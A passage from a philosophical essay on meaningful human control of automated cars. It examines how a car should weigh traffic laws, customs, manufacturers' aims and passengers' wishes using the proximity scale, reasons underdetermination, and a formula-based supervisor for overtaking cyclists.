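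Sometimes a better reading of the law removes the conflict. A British expert pointed out that drivers in the UK may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour, so they expected the car to pass. The British and American rules are equally distal, so a designer has to know what each permits.

Five of the experts expected the passenger to take the wheel and overtake, but John's car would have stopped her. A less drastic policy would keep the car behind the line while it drives itself but let her take over, unless that would put somebody in immediate danger. She would then break the law herself and be responsible for it, which fits the purpose of meaningful human control rather well. This policy doesn't help a passenger who can't drive or whose car has no steering wheel.

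### Two norms that conflict

Suppose John's wreck lies on a stretch of road where the law forbids stopping. The duty to rescue requires the car to stop, and the ban requires it to drive on. Both are legal norms, and it is hard to say which is more distal. If they are equally distal, neither conflicts with a more distal reason, so rule 1 allows both. Rule 2 then requires the car to follow the more proximal norm, but neither is more proximal.

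Lawyers have their own principles for resolving such conflicts. A more specific law usually prevails over a more general one, and a later law over an earlier one. Both principles tend to favour the less distal norm, since distal reasons usually come earlier and are more general. A third principle, that a higher source of law prevails over a lower one, fits the scale better, because a constitution is usually older and more general than a parking by-law. But a constitution prevails because of its legal rank, so a constitutional amendment passed last week would still prevail over a by-law from 1950.

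Laws can also conflict with customs. On some motorways nearly everyone drives faster than the limit, and Suryana notes that a car that keeps exactly to the limit may make the road less safe. One of the experts therefore wanted cars to adapt to realistic traffic speeds. The government's limit is a distal reason, but so is a custom that drivers have followed for decades. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) gives society's values and norms as its example of distal reasons. Under the two rules, the car should speed if society is more distal than the government. If the government is more distal, the car should keep to the limit and perhaps cause a collision. Neither answer depends on how dangerous speeding would be on that road.

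Customs also differ between places. Another of Suryana's experts explained that cyclists in the Netherlands usually keep riding until a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, whereas people in California might consider this improper or even immoral. A car moved from one place to the other would have to identify which custom applied, but the scale orders the two customs the same way in both places.

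### A manufacturer that wants data

Suppose a carmaker wants recordings from inside its cars to develop future software, and a passenger about to make a private phone call tells the car not to record her. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules seem to apply, although they do not discuss such a case. The company's aim covers many years and thousands of cars, with each recording a small step towards it, while the passenger's refusal covers one trip. The company's reason is therefore more distal, and since the two reasons conflict, the car records her under these rules.

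This result is bad because the company's plan overrides hers merely by being bigger and older. It would be just as bad if the manufacturer were a single inventor, so the problem doesn't depend on the objection that a company's control isn't human control.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that a privacy statute is even more distal. If the statute forbids recording without consent, it blocks the company's plan, and the passenger is not recorded. But in a country without such a statute, her refusal would not count at all against the company's plan. Most people would say that in both countries she has a claim not to be recorded, and that this claim is one of the reasons for passing a privacy law.

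They could also say that the tracking condition covers only relevant reasons, and that the company's reason isn't relevant. That seems right, but then the judgement about relevance is what protects the passenger, and somebody has to make that judgement before comparing distances.

The passenger might defend herself by saying that she objects to the car recording this call because she values privacy, and that a value is more distal than a business plan. The company can answer that it values innovation. The accordion effect lets us explain almost any action by a nearby intention or by a distant value, so almost anybody can claim a distal reason. Even the football fan who wants to see the kick-off may value friendship, if she always watches with the same friends. If the more abstract description wins, the procedure rewards skill at describing reasons.

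There is some evidence that people find it hard to place reasons on the scale. Suryana and his colleagues sorted the experts' statements into four levels adapted from it: moral, strategic, tactical and operational. They measured the coders' initial agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons, and another reached 0.62 for tactical ones. The scores were only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The researchers settled their differences by discussion.

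Some of the statements were ambiguous, and engineers working on a particular car would have more context. The good score for moral reasons also suggests that people can often tell a norm or value from other considerations, the distinction that matters most when a law conflicts with a passenger's wish. But the low scores are a reason not to rely on finer distinctions, such as the one between a company's business plan and a passenger's plan for the day.

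Distance has some connection with authority. Distal reasons tend to be general, and people often adopt them in advance, when they are calmer and have more time to think. Public rules have usually gone through a procedure in which several people could object. These are good reasons to prefer a traffic law to a passenger's impulse, but they concern how the law came about, and a distal reason can lack all of these merits. A law that makes cars report passengers of a certain religion is as distal as a duty to rescue. A rule might also exclude a driver's impatience from consideration altogether, as Raz's exclusionary reasons do, but only if it had legitimate authority. The scale can help designers list the people whose reasons might matter, but it doesn't show whose reasons should prevail.

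### When reasons favour neither option

So far I have assumed that each case has a right answer, which the two rules sometimes miss. Kozlovski argues that there often isn't one. He calls this reasons underdetermination, where the reasons for two options establish neither that one is better nor that they are equally good.

His main example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. There are good reasons for each, and neither need be better. But it would be odd to call them equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should make law the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

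Kozlovski distinguishes underdetermination from the lack of a common unit. We can't measure justice in units, but we can still say that an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas. When a case is underdetermined, we can't make even this kind of comparison.

The car behind the cyclist may be in such a situation. Passing saves the passenger's time and may relieve the cyclist, while staying behind respects the line and avoids the opposite lane. Kozlovski holds that tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them, and act on the balance. But if a careful person who knew all the facts could reasonably choose either action, weighing the reasons doesn't determine what the car should do. One car could overtake and another stay behind, and both might have responded properly to every relevant reason.

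This makes tracking harder to test. If a car is tracking reasons, its behaviour should change when the reasons change. But where the reasons leave two options open, a small change in them may still leave both open, so we learn little if the car behaves as before. Testers would do better to use situations where the reasons clearly favour one action, such as when a lorry is approaching in the opposite lane.

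Kozlovski says none of the existing proposals solves the problem. Tracking only normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposes, or setting explicit moral limits can still leave several options open. The proximity scale could settle every choice if each reason had a numerical "proximity value", but he thinks designers would have to invent the unit. He compares this to calculating the ideal punishment for soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages, where an officer must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation.

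This criticism is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters. We can order reasons without a unit, just as we can line people up by height without a ruler. Kozlovski's worry applies better to what the order is supposed to measure. The two rules produce a verdict whenever the conflicting reasons are at different distances, even if the reasons themselves favour neither option. The verdict then looks like the result of weighing the reasons when it isn't.

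Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing in such cases, but leaves open whether either would work for machines under meaningful human control. One is to make a vague standard more precise. An engineer could define a "safe gap" as 1.5 metres, knowing that 1.4 or 1.6 would be equally defensible. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Once the would-be clarinettist commits to music, she has more reason to practise than to read contracts.

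Chang's idea raises the question of who should make the commitment for a car. The passenger should make it when the choice mainly affects her, such as a choice between a scenic road and a quick one. When the choice affects people outside the car, there is a good case for a public decision. For example, other people will rely on whatever speed limit the road authority picks. Underdetermination therefore gives cars a reason to follow some norms against their users' wishes. The reason is that somebody had to choose and had the standing to do so, and it applies even when the norm is new.

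Some theorists think a system that advises people should decline to make a recommendation when the reasons are underdetermined. This might suit a program that helps doctors allocate organs, although Kozlovski warns that such a program could be of little use if these cases are common. A car can't decline in the same way, because staying behind the cyclist is itself one of the options.

Underdetermination also makes it harder for people to answer for what a machine did. If the car overtakes and there is an accident, "the passenger was late" doesn't explain why her lateness outweighed the reasons for waiting. In Kozlovski's organ example, the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built into the program. The engineer who approved the car's overtaking policy should also be able to say that waiting was reasonable too, and to identify who chose between waiting and overtaking.

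### A policy-maker in a formula

Philosophers haven't settled these questions, but some engineers have already written legal norms into software as somebody's reason. Suryana and four co-authors presented one such system at a robotics conference in 2025, and the work is also a chapter of his dissertation. The system supervises a simulated car that meets a slow cyclist on a two-way road. It scores from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour satisfies a policy-maker, the cyclist and the driver.

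The policy-maker's score is 1 as long as the car stays on its own side of the centre line. If the car crosses it by a distance *d*, the score falls to e^(−0.2*d*). The driver's score is 1 until the car has followed the cyclist closely for longer than the driver finds acceptable. After *t* further seconds, it falls to e^(−0.2*t*). The cyclist's score is the product of a safety score, which depends on the distance between car and bicycle, and a comfort score, which depends on how long the car has been too close.

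If any score drops below its threshold, the supervisor makes the car plan a new path. The car's planner looks for a path that is short, smooth, clear of obstacles and lawful, and weights each of these aims. Suryana reports that simulations of overtaking support the approach, because the supervisor prompted the car to replan when its path no longer matched people's reasons.

Unlike under the two rules, no reason defeats another because of its distance, and any of the three people can trigger a new plan. But if every path leaves somebody dissatisfied, the result will presumably depend on the planner's weights, including the one for breaking traffic rules. An engineer sets those weights, and so still has to choose how much the norm counts against the user's reasons.

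Setting the constants also involves such a choice. If we measure *d* in metres, crossing the line by one metre lowers the policy-maker's score to 0.82, and one second of excessive waiting lowers the driver's score by the same amount. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, the car would replan for the driver after about 3.5 seconds of excessive waiting, but for the policy-maker only when it was about 3.5 metres over the line. Suryana says that designers can adjust the constants and thresholds, but it is hard to see what fact would make one exchange rate between metres and seconds correct. Kozlovski warned about this kind of invented unit.

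A solid line normally prohibits any crossing, but this formula treats a small crossing as a small fault. Suryana justifies this by citing experts who preferred the car to overtake gently and return to its lane promptly. He also draws on research into human behaviour for the cyclist's and driver's scores. Nobody seems to have asked a road authority how serious it considers a one-metre crossing. The policy-maker was a person with an intention in the interviews, but in the simulation the same label "represents regulatory authorities". The formula would be the same whether the policy-maker is an individual or an institution, so its success in a simulation can't support one reading over the other.

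The simulation tests whether the car complies with an institution's rule, not whether the institution controls the car. The policy-maker's formula includes the car's distance from the centre line but not what the line means. If the road authority replaced the solid lines with a broken one, which drivers may cross, the score would still fall whenever the car crossed it, until an engineer changed the formula. Suryana's later studies, which use Tesla drivers' accounts of their experiences and a driving simulator, don't test institutional control either, because he restricts his empirical analyses to safety as a reason.

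In his review of work on automated driving, Calvert reports a design approach that comes closer to institutional control. Designers, regulators or society would control a vehicle from a distance through "explicit distal updating". For example, a regulator might change a rule, and the vehicle would change its behaviour in response. This is a design proposal, not an experiment with a regulator.

An experiment would have to vary what the institution wants and keep the road and the passengers' wishes as constant as possible. A road authority could lift a ban on overtaking on some streets, leave it in force on similar ones, and measure how many cars changed their behaviour and how soon. On a closed track, it could also issue a faulty order and withdraw it an hour later, to see whether the cars followed the correction or kept obeying a rule the authority no longer had.
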